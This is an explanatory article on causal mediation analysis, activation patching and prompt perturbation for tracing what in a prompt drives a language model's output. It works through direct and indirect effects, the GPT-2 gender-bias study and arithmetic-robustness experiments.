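# Causal mediation analysis and input perturbation for finding what in a prompt drives a language model's output

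## Prompt elements, content and surface structure

Causal mediation analysis and input perturbation are related methods for finding which parts of a prompt a language model's answer depends on. Both involve changing something and running the model again. In input perturbation, a researcher deletes a word, rewords a sentence or swaps a number in the prompt, then compares the new output with the old one. Causal mediation analysis, which came to machine learning from statistics, splits the effect of a change into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Researchers need such methods because a model can reach a right answer in more than one way. It may have worked from what the question asks, or the wording and layout may have resembled its training text closely enough to produce the right answer anyway.

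*Prompt sensitivity* usually means large differences in output that follow from minor or seemingly irrelevant changes to the input (*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, 2025). *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which changing only separator characters and label styles moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. These are old results from old models, and researchers disagree about how much of the effect was real.

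A *prompt element* here means any part of the input that one can change separately, such as a word, a clause, a worked example, an instruction or the format.

### From text to output

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which are roughly pieces of words (*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) describes them as subwords). "What is 50 times 20?" might become six tokens, though tokenizers differ in how they cut up numbers. The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, the *token embedding*. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives typical sizes for a small model of about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and about 768 numbers for each. The embedding of "20" is the same in "20 sheep" as in "50 times 20".

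Context enters in the layers. Each layer adds two updates to the numbers at every token position, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes, in slightly different notation, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the *activation* at that position after layer $\ell$. The attention update brings in information from earlier positions, so the activation at "20" can come to carry something about "50" and "times". The feed-forward update transforms whatever has gathered at the position. After the last layer the model converts the activation at the final position into one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

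$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The system then draws a token from these probabilities or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). It appends the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

A researcher can intervene on the words, the embeddings or the later activations. Editing the words requires no access to the model's internals. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, which is to remove one token and take the resulting fall in the answer's probability as an estimate of that token's importance. At the embeddings, a researcher can add random noise to the numbers that represent "20" while leaving the other tokens alone. This allows finer changes than any rewording, but the result may be an *off-distribution input*, one unlike anything in the model's training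 data.

For later activations, the standard technique is *activation patching*, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain with a pair of prompts in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". What the test measures depends on how the two prompts differ. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the prompt's language. Similarly, editing a prompt's wording reveals only the effects of what differs between the original and edited versions.

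### Where content ends and wording begins

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, use "What is 50 times 20?" as an example, and it serves well because so little is going on in it. The *content* is what the question asks together with the facts that fix its correct answer: here two numbers and an operation. The *surface structure* is the wording, word order, sentence pattern and format, all of which can vary while the correct answer stays at 1000. (Han and colleagues call content "deep structure", a term from Noam Chomsky's linguistics.)

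| Edit | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | What is 50 times 20? | 1000 |
| Changes the content | What is 50 times 10? | 500 |
| Only rewords | How much is 20 multiplied by 50? | 1000 |
| Keeps the pattern, loses the sense | What is chair times Tuesday? | None |

If the output depends on the prompt's content rather than its wording, changing the 20 to a 10 should change the answer to 500, and the rewording should leave it at 1000. The nonsense prompt has no right answer, but it can test whether the pattern "What is … times …?" is enough by itself to make the model give a confident number. Han and colleagues generate their own edits by masking, rephrasing, replacing or swapping words.

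The content edit in the table also changes the wording. "10" and "20" are different tokens with different embeddings, and "50 times 10" may well be the more common phrase in training text. If the output changes, some of the change could come from these differences. Han and colleagues state that one cannot alter the content without altering the surface. A rewording can leave the content unchanged, however, which suggests the usual remedy of comparing the effect of each content edit with that of a rewording of about the same size.

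An edit that seems to change only the wording can also alter a fact. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists "seemingly trivial scenario alterations" that defeat language models, including replacing an opaque container with a transparent one in a false-belief task. In such a task, a character has a false belief about what is in a container because she cannot see inside. If the container is transparent, she can see inside, so the correct answer changes. This is therefore an edit of content by the definition above. A model that keeps giving the old answer fails to respond to a relevant change, which is the opposite fault from giving a wrong answer because of a new separator.

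### Changes in the answer

The crudest outcome measure is whether the answer changes at all. Outputs are strings, which cannot be subtracted, so Han and colleagues score each edited question 1 if the output differs from the original and 0 if it does not, then average the scores. This method can count a change in wording or format as a change in the answer, since "1000", "1,000" and "The product is one thousand" are different strings that give the same answer.

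In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, scoring the open model Gemma-2 by the likelihood it assigned to each answer option gave accuracies from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model instead judged whether Gemma-2's written response matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is an artifact of rigid scoring.

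That is persuasive for average accuracy, but the human check in the same work is less reassuring about individual questions. Annotators found that correctness was the same under all twelve templates for 73% of questions and changed under at least one template for the other 27%, and on the difficult science set GPQA-Diamond the figure was 48%. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in average accuracy, but each one counts in an intervention study. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) also cites newer work in which changing only the word choice, with the task held fixed, shifted output quality. Some real sensitivity therefore remains, though scoring probably accounts for much of the largest early numbers.

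Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. An edit might lower the probability of "1000" from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the greedy answer, so many studies record the probability instead. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If a tokenizer splits "1000" in two and the model assigns the halves 0.9 and 0.4, the answer has probability 0.36. Longer answers get smaller products because more probabilities are multiplied, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.6.

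Experiments on a model's interior more often report the *logit difference*, the gap between the raw scores of two candidate outputs, say "1000" and "500". For single tokens it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, because the denominator in the softmax cancels:

$$z_{1000} - z_{500} = \ln\frac{p_{1000}}{p_{500}}$$

Logit difference is attractive because, unlike probability, it does not flatten out near certainty. Adding 2 to the logit of an answer at 50% raises its probability to 88%, but adding 2 at 99% raises it by less than one point. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22. An intervention can therefore look large on one scale and negligible on the other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, the last token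 of a sentence's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

### Confidence, calibration error and AUROC

*Token-probability confidence* is the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives. *Stated confidence*, which papers often call verbalized confidence, is what the model reports when asked, such as "I am 80% sure". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one but not the other.

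Confidence measured by token probability also depends heavily on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models and four question-answering datasets, fixed each answer the model had given, and computed the probability of that same answer after different preceding texts. The mean score was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a short guess and a probability. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess made the largest single contribution to the improved ranking of right over wrong answers. A plausible explanation is that a bare question leaves the model free to begin with "The answer is", so "1000" on its own scores low even when the arithmetic is good. The score mixes confidence in the answer with the likelihood of that wording.

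Stated confidence can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to mathematics questions from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

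To judge either kind of confidence one compares it with how often the answers are correct. *Calibration* is the closeness of that match, and the usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $b$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

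$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.5. It gets three of the first five right and two of the second five. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, and since each bin holds half the answers, the ECE is their average, 0.2.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how answers rank by confidence, not on the level of confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers above form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 4, so AUROC is (9 + 12/2)/25 = 0.6. Guessing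 gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

ECE and AUROC can disagree completely. If all ten answers get a confidence of 0.5, which is the overall accuracy, ECE is zero but AUROC is only 0.5, because confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. If the right answers instead get 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.98, AUROC is perfect but ECE is almost 0.49. A study that reports only one of these measures therefore leaves out information readers need.

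### Intervention as against correlation

High accuracy is weak evidence of what a model used, because any cue that correlates with the right answer can produce it. Han and colleagues showed this with CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels. They fine-tuned Llama-3 on versions of the data in which mentions of a social identity were increasingly associated with the label "toxic". On test comments where the association held, accuracy stayed high as the association in the training data strengthened, while their measure of dependence on content fell.

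A correlation between a word and an output doesn't show that the word caused the output. If a model correctly answers 90% of the logged prompts that contain "calculate" and 70% of the rest, the word may help, or people may use it mostly in simple arithmetic questions, which the model answers well. To test this, one can insert "calculate" into the other prompts and run them again. If accuracy stays at 70%, the word was only a marker of easy questions. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the log gives $P(Y \mid X = x)$, the distribution of outputs among prompts that already contain the word, and the experiment gives $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$, the distribution when someone inserts it. Language models are unusually good subjects for such experiments because a model with fixed weights can run on both versions of a prompt with no memory of either, whereas a person would see the second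 version after having seen the first.

Changing only the wording of a prompt is not enough to show whether a model uses its content. A model that multiplies correctly may still fail when the prompt contains an odd separator, and a program that always prints "1000" passes every rewording test without using any content. Han and colleagues edited both the wording and the content of questions that models had already answered correctly. Masking the essential word lowered accuracy a great deal, while masking a word beside it lowered accuracy only slightly. This counts against the view that these models, all from 2024 or earlier, were only matching the sentence pattern. It is weaker evidence that they multiplied, because a model that had merely memorized "What is 50 times 20?" would also lose its cue when the 50 was masked.

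## Direct and indirect effects in theory

Suppose someone edits a prompt and the probability of the answer "1000" falls from 0.90 to 0.20. The edit could have caused this drop through several routes inside the model, and the size of the drop alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Epidemiologists have the same problem with treatments. Giving up smoking lowers the risk of a heart attack, perhaps partly by lowering blood pressure and partly for other reasons. In 1992, James Robins and Sander Greenland defined these shares. They called the share that bypasses the mediator (here, blood pressure) the "pure direct effect", as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl kept their definition, renamed it the "natural" direct effect, and extended the idea to effects that travel along any chosen set of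 paths.

One of Pearl's examples shows why the total effect can mislead. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which make thrombosis more likely. These opposing effects could leave a total effect near zero. Similarly, an edit to a prompt could have a total effect near zero if it made the question clearer but the format less familiar.

### Four effects

Let $X$ be the thing a researcher changes, from $x_0$ to $x_1$, let $M$ be the mediator and let $Y$ be the outcome. $Y(x,m)$ is the value the outcome would take if someone set $X$ to $x$ and $M$ to $m$. Statisticians call such values *potential outcomes*, since most of them describe situations that never happen. Left alone, the mediator takes the value $m_0$ under $x_0$ and $m_1$ under $x_1$. The four effects are then

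$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(x_1,m_1) - Y(x_0,m_0)\\
\text{controlled direct effect at } m &= Y(x_1,m) - Y(x_0,m)\\
\text{natural direct effect} &= Y(x_1,m_0) - Y(x_0,m_0)\\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= Y(x_0,m_1) - Y(x_0,m_0)
\end{aligned}
$$

For a population, one averages each difference over its members, whose $m_0$ and $m_1$ may all differ.

Pearl explains direct and indirect effects with the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. To measure the controlled direct effect, a doctor would give everyone the same dose of aspirin and compare patients with and without the drug. The natural direct effect is the change in the disease from giving each patient the drug but only as much aspirin as he would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the change from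 withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as he would have taken with it.

The controlled and natural direct effects can differ. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works for him only if he takes aspirin. The patient's natural direct effect is zero, because he takes no aspirin when untreated and the drug does nothing without it. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a normal dose is not zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing for him, his natural indirect effect is zero too, yet the treatment cures him because it combines the drug with aspirin.

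There is no controlled indirect effect. Fixing the mediator blocks the path through it and leaves the direct path, but the direct path contains no variable to fix. Pearl instead isolated the indirect effect by keeping $X$ at $x_0$ and setting the mediator to the value it would have if $X$ were $x_1$.

### An invented example with interaction

The numbers in this example are invented. Let $x_0$ be "What is 50 times 20?" and $x_1$ be "What is 50 times 10?". The mediator is the attention update at one middle layer, and the outcome is the probability of "1000".

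| Prompt | Run that supplies the attention update | Potential outcome | Probability of "1000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times 20 | 50 times 20 | $Y(x_0,m_0)$ | 0.90 |
| 50 times 10 | 50 times 10 | $Y(x_1,m_1)$ | 0.20 |
| 50 times 10 | 50 times 20 | $Y(x_1,m_0)$ | 0.70 |
| 50 times 20 | 50 times 10 | $Y(x_0,m_1)$ | 0.50 |

The total effect is 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70. The natural direct effect is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20 and the natural indirect effect is 0.50 − 0.90 = −0.40. Together they make −0.60, so −0.10 is missing. That remainder is the *interaction* between the two paths:

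$$Y(x_1,m_1) - Y(x_1,m_0) - Y(x_0,m_1) + Y(x_0,m_0) = -0.10$$

Replacing the attention update causes a drop of 0.40 when the prompt contains "20" and 0.50 when it contains "10". The share of the effect that passes through this layer is therefore 57% or 71%, depending on which prompt one holds fixed, and neither figure is more correct.

Pearl proved a relation that does hold exactly. The total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from $x_1$ back to $x_0$. The reverse indirect effect starts from the edited prompt and puts the old attention update back, so it is 0.70 − 0.20 = +0.50, and

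$$-0.20 - (+0.50) = -0.70$$

In a linear system, the reverse change would have the same size as the forward one but the opposite sign (+0.40 here), and the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total effect. With interaction, subtracting the natural indirect effect from the total effect gives −0.30, the direct effect with the mediator at $m_1$, instead of the natural direct effect of −0.20.

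The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the four probabilities in the table become 2.20, −1.39, 0.85 and 0. The total effect is then −3.58 and the interaction is about −0.04, which is 1% of the total instead of 14%. Two researchers with the same four runs could therefore disagree about whether the paths interact at all if they use different scales.

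Social scientists traditionally fitted one linear equation for the mediator and another for the outcome, then multiplied two coefficients to get the indirect effect. In *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010) object that this approach doesn't define the effect independently of a particular statistical model, gives no way to specify the key assumption behind the estimate, and is hard to extend to nonlinear cases. Language models are nonlinear, so their direct and indirect effects should be defined using potential outcomes.

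### Assumptions needed with data from people

In a trial, researchers observe $Y(x_1,m_1)$ for treated patients and $Y(x_0,m_0)$ for untreated ones, but never $Y(x_1,m_0)$. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, notes that observing it would require testing the same people twice, first untreated to learn their $m_0$ and then treated, which is rarely feasible. Researchers who want the natural effects must therefore infer $Y(x_1,m_0)$ from other people, which requires assumptions.

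Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that a condition they call *sequential ignorability* is enough. Write $C$ for traits measured before treatment, and $x$ and $x'$ for any two treatment values, equal or not. The condition has two parts:

$$\{Y(x',m),\,M(x)\} \perp X \mid C \qquad\qquad Y(x',m) \perp M(x) \mid X = x,\, C$$

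The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". On the left, among people with the same traits, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would respond. On the right, among people with the same traits and the same treatment, the level of the mediator is as good as random. Imai and colleagues also require *positivity*, which means that every level of the mediator has some chance of occurring under each treatment. Where all this holds, and leaving $C$ out for brevity, ordinary averages give the natural effects:

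$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{NDE} &= \sum_m \big[E(Y \mid x_1,m) - E(Y \mid x_0,m)\big]\,P(m \mid x_0)\\
\text{NIE} &= \sum_m E(Y \mid x_0,m)\,\big[P(m \mid x_1) - P(m \mid x_0)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The direct effect is the average difference in outcome between treated and untreated people at the same mediator level, weighted by how common each level is without treatment. The indirect effect is the change in untreated people's average outcome when the mix of mediator levels shifts to what it would be with treatment.

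Randomizing the treatment guarantees the independence on the left but not the one on the right. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with a political psychology experiment in which 136 students watched one of two newscasts, identical except for the last story, about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. The hypothesis was that the public-order version would lower tolerance for the Klan by making viewers care more about order. But conservative students might already care more about order and also have more sympathy for the Klan. The experimenters could randomize the newscast but not the students' attitudes, and no test on the resulting data can rule out such a confounder.

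Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that if the treatment changes a third variable that influences both mediator and outcome, the natural effects are unidentifiable in most settings, even when that variable is measured. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) restates this result. According to *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012), Robins and Richardson object to calling the condition "sequential ignorability" because the term already had another meaning.

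### The mixed state in a network and in a text

Most of this apparatus is unnecessary for a neural network, because researchers can run the mixed state directly. With activation patching, the researcher inserts the attention update from "What is 50 times 20?" into a run on "What is 50 times 10?", and the resulting probability of "1000" is $Y(x_1,m_0)$. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that such an experiment avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that one unit can't be observed under two different treatments. No unmeasured trait can confound the comparison, because the researcher sets both the prompt and the mediator. The result is exact for the patched state, but the patched activations may be off-distribution, unlike those the model normally produces.

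The advantage disappears when the mediator is a property of the text. Suppose $X$ is the content of a question and $M$ is its surface structure, and we want to know how much of the effect of editing the content comes from the accompanying change in wording. For an edit from "What is 50 times 20?" to "What is 50 times 10?", the natural direct effect requires a prompt that asks for 50 times 10 in the original words, and the natural indirect effect requires one that asks for 50 times 20 in the new words. A treated patient could conceivably take the dose of aspirin he would have taken untreated, but these prompts are contradictions. In the terms of Imai and colleagues, positivity fails because the wording "What is 50 times 20?" has probability zero among questions that ask for 50 times 10. More data would not help, since the missing cases are impossible rather than rare.

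A researcher can change a number in a prompt while holding the sentence pattern, punctuation and layout fixed, but the wording, which is also part of the surface structure, has to change. A language model receives only tokens, so strictly there is no path from content to answer that bypasses the wording. Researchers can instead hope to measure which features of the wording the model uses, and Han and colleagues accordingly call what their edits measure an approximated direct effect.

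Effects are even harder to attribute when an edit changes several things at once. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2024) give an example of an alternative sentence for the concept of leadership. A leader who "commanded his team with firmness" and enforced strict policies becomes one who "guided their team with understanding" under flexible ones. The pronoun, the tone and the policies all change. A model's output might well differ between the two sentences, but nobody could attribute the difference to any one of these changes.

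### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought causal mediation analysis to language models, with gender bias in the GPT-2 models of 2019 as the test case. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and recorded the ratio of the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype to that of the pronoun that fits it:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

For this prompt the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. The intervention replaced "nurse" with "man", which moved the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4% and the ratio to 13.1. Because ratios varied so much between prompts, Vig and colleagues measured proportional changes. In the notation used above, with $Y$ now standing for the ratio,

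$$\text{TE} = \frac{Y(x_1,m_1)}{Y(x_0,m_0)} - 1 \qquad \text{NDE} = \frac{Y(x_1,m_0)}{Y(x_0,m_0)} - 1 \qquad \text{NIE} = \frac{Y(x_0,m_1)}{Y(x_0,m_0)} - 1$$

and the total effect for the nurse is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They built 2,873 such prompts from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest version, against 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the effect comes from training.

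These totals reflect more than bias. An unbiased model would have a ratio of 1 for the nurse, but its ratio for the man could still be 13.1 because of ordinary English usage, and its total effect would then be 12.1. The swap also removes the occupation from the sentence, along with the ambiguity about gender.

Vig and colleagues studied two kinds of mediators, neurons and attention heads. A *neuron*, in this literature, is a single number within an activation, and they intervened on neurons at the position of the profession word. An *attention head* is one of several units in a layer that each compute how much one token position draws on the others. For the heads, they used longer prompts, mostly from a dataset called Winobias, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the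 farmer. The intervention changed "she" to "he".

In GPT-2 small, replacing the attention weights of 10 heads matched the effect of replacing those of all 144, and most of the first heads chosen were in the middle layers. About 4% of neurons, mostly in the embeddings and the first layer, were enough to match the effect of all of them. But for the head results, Vig and colleagues dropped every Winobias example with a negative total effect and the quarter of the rest with the smallest effects. This left 87 of 160 examples for GPT-2 small and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249.

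The effects of single heads added up to within about 11% of the joint effect in every version of the model. The effects of single neurons in GPT-2 small added up to only 4.0, while replacing all the neurons together gave 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy. Some of it may be a product of the ratio scale, on which separate contributions multiply. Ten neurons that each multiplied the ratio by 1.1, without interacting, would together raise it by 159%, although their separate effects add up to 100%. The joint figure also doesn't show where the effect is located, because replacing every neuron at the profession word amounts to changing the word. The indirect effect then equals the total effect, and the direct effect is zero by definition.

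For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is so nonlinear. They showed that the sum is exact whenever the mediator has the same effect under both prompts, a condition that the invented example violates by 0.10. Across heads and examples, a line fitted to the mediator's effects under the two prompts had a slope of 1.04 and an $R^2$ of 0.78, so the condition held roughly on average, with considerable scatter. The whole explanation may be that the Winobias effects were small, since nearly any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range.

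The findings also held in two other models that predict text from left to right, with some differences in where the neurons were located. They held less well in BERT and its relatives, which fill in masked words. In one large BERT model, the indirect effects looked concentrated in a few heads or spread out, depending on how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations. Rocchetti and Ferrara object that effect sizes in this line of work have no absolute scale, so researchers can rank effects within a study but cannot say whether BERT is more biased than GPT-2.

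Later researchers applied the method to other abilities, including arithmetic. Rocchetti and Ferrara describe a study that used prompts such as "How much is $n_1$ plus $n_2$?" and changed the numbers or the operation between runs. The important sites were early feed-forward layers at the number tokens, attention in the middle layers at the end of the prompt, and late feed-forward layers at the last token. This suggests that attention carries the numbers to the last position, where the late layers process them.

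### How the choice of mediator limits the findings

The arithmetic result is about layers because the experimenters swapped layers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and sorts studies by the kind of mediator they use. The table gives the main kinds, with rough numbers for GPT-2 small.

| Mediator | Candidates in GPT-2 small | What an intervention can find | Main difficulty |
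|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 12 | The region where something happens | Mixes many kinds of information |
| Attention head | 144 | Movement of information between tokens | One head can have several roles |
| Neuron | Thousands | A very small site | Often responds to unrelated things |
| Direction | Infinitely many | A concept spread over many neurons | Someone has to learn it from data |

A *direction* is a weighted sum of neurons, such as $d = \alpha a_i + \beta a_j + \dots$, where the weights are not part of the model. Many researchers think that models store concepts this way, because a layer can then represent far more concepts than it has neurons. If so, a search through single neurons will mostly find fragments of concepts. Each neuron could have little effect on the answer even where the layer as a whole accounts for nearly all of the effect. The gap between 4.0 and 112.3 in GPT-2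 small is consistent with this, though Vig and colleagues did not test directions.

Disabling an attention head can produce a false negative, because other heads sometimes compensate and the output barely changes even though the disabled head had been responsible for it. Whole layers are easy to test exhaustively, but the results don't show how the model encodes the information.

The search method matters as much. With a finite list of mediators, one can try each in turn, which takes at least one run per candidate. Trying every combination of $n$ neurons would take $2^n$ runs, which is impractical. Gradient-based methods estimate all the effects in a few passes, but Mueller and colleagues class them as approximations that are not strictly causal and not always accurate. Directions need a different approach. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations, can find a direction that correlates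 with a concept, but the model may not use that direction, so an intervention is needed to check.

Other methods test for a variable that the researcher has guessed, and they can only confirm or reject the guess. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. One team looked for a representation of which squares were black and which were white. Later work found that the model instead represented them as "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", which switch with every turn. Researchers who test for surface structure and content inside a model could also be looking for the wrong variables, because the model may not divide its input that way.

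Definitions also differ between studies. Mueller and colleagues subtract the intervened outcome from the normal one, so the natural indirect effect of −0.40 in the invented example would appear as +0.40. They also let the replacement value come from any source, such as another prompt, an average over many prompts, or zero. Only a value taken from the edited prompt gives the natural indirect effect of that edit. With an average or zero, there is no second prompt, so there is no total effect for the indirect effect to be part of. Another variant adds noise to the embeddings and then restores clean activations, with the noised prompt taking the place of the edited one.

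The 2026 journal version of the survey still finds that most studies use ad hoc evaluations, which makes it hard to know whether a new kind of mediator is an improvement. The 2024 text suggests that if researchers could locate the whole set of components that handle syntax, they could measure that set's indirect effect on question answering. A weak effect would hint that the model answers from a mixture of surface cues without properly parsing the question. Such a set would cross many layers, however, and in 2024 Mueller and colleagues knew of no automatic method that could search all the candidate sets in a network.

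## Paired edits to content and to wording

Researchers who cannot isolate the components that handle syntax can still compare the effects of content and wording by editing the prompt. They pair each content edit with a rewording of about the same size in about the same place. For example, "What is 50 times 20?" could be changed to "What is 50 times 10?" and, separately, reworded as "What does 50 times 20 make?". If the model's answer changes only after the content edit, it depended on something that only that edit changed.

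### Changing the numbers, the operation and the story

*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to school arithmetic problems, such as one about Mark, who has 12 trees and plants 13 more. It splits each problem into its numbers $N$ and a template $T$, and splits the template into the operation $O$ and the remaining text $S$. A correct solver works out the operation from the template, applies it to the numbers to get the true result $G$, and gives that as the response $R$. In the paper's causal graph, this is the path from $O$ and $N$ through $G$ to $R$. The graph also has direct arrows from $S$ to $R$ and from $N$ to $R$, which a correct solver would lack. A model would have the direct arrow from $N$ to $R$ if it answered "200" because "100" and "200" often occur together, without doing any addition.

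Nobody can change the operation without changing some words, so Stolfo and colleagues used four kinds of edit.

| What changes | Before | After | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and result | 87 candies for 29 friends | 35 candies for 5 friends | 3, then 7 |
| Numbers only | 13 buildings of 10 classrooms | 65 buildings of 2 classrooms | 130 both times |
| Story and operation | 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles has | 23 pounds of shells, plus 6 more | 17, then 29 |
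| Story only | 6 cases of 17 T-shirts | 17 friends on a 6-ticket ride | 102 both times |

Each effect is an average distance $\delta$ between the model's distribution over answers before the edit, $P$, and after it, $P'$. For the numbers,

$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}_{n'}\big[\delta(P,P')\big] \qquad \text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}_{n' \mid G}\big[\delta(P,P')\big]$$

where the new numbers $n'$ on the right must leave the result $G$ as it was. In practice they chose the numbers on the left so that the result did change. The template gets the same treatment, with the operation held fixed for the direct effect. The influence of the operation alone has to be guessed from the gap between the two template effects.

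Stolfo and colleagues measured $\delta$ in two ways. One is 1 if the model's most probable answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. The other is a relative change in confidence,

$$\delta_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(g)-P'(g)}{P'(g)} + \frac{P'(g')-P(g')}{P(g')}\right)$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the correct results before and after the edit. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of the old result from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of the new one from 0.05 to 0.5. The two terms are 5 and 9, so the effect is 7.

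These measures can disagree badly. In GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022 with 20 billion parameters, the total effect of the numbers was about 1,000 times the direct effect by the confidence measure. Yet the model's top answer changed almost as often when the result stayed the same as when it changed. The confidence measure works with ratios, so a correct result that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 contributes 99 to the sum, even though the model still wouldn't give it as its answer. When an edit preserves the result, the formula reduces to

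$$\delta_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(r + \frac{1}{r}\right) - 1, \qquad r = \frac{P(g)}{P'(g)}$$

and halving the probability gives 0.25 whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.008 to 0.004. This helps explain why the Davinci versions of GPT-3 had the highest direct effects by confidence but low ones by changed answers. Their probabilities moved a good deal while the top answer stayed in place.

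The experiment covered thirteen models, from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-3, and used 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three. Stolfo and colleagues rewrote each question as an unfinished statement ("the number of trees that he will have is"), so that the next token had to be the answer. Most of the smaller models changed their answers about equally often after either kind of edit. With two numbers, Davinci-003, by contrast, changed its answer in 17% of cases when the result stayed the same, and the reported gap of 84% between total and direct effects puts its total effect close to the maximum of 1. The gap for the story was 76%.

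With three numbers, the share of pairs in which the model's answer changed rose from 17% to 87%. Stolfo and colleagues reasonably interpret this as brittleness, but it isn't good evidence that the model had switched to surface cues. Thirteen buildings of 10 classrooms and 65 buildings of 2 require different calculations that happen to give the same result, so this edit changes content too. A model that attempts both calculations but often makes mistakes will often give two different answers. Both answers can be right only when they agree, so with 13% agreement, the model's accuracy over those pairs is at most 56.5%, or 36% if its errors on the two problems were independent. The 87% may mostly reflect Davinci-003's inability to solve three-number problems without writing out intermediate steps. Consistent with this, accuracy correlated negatively across templates with both direct effects (−0.26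 for the numbers and −0.36 for the story).

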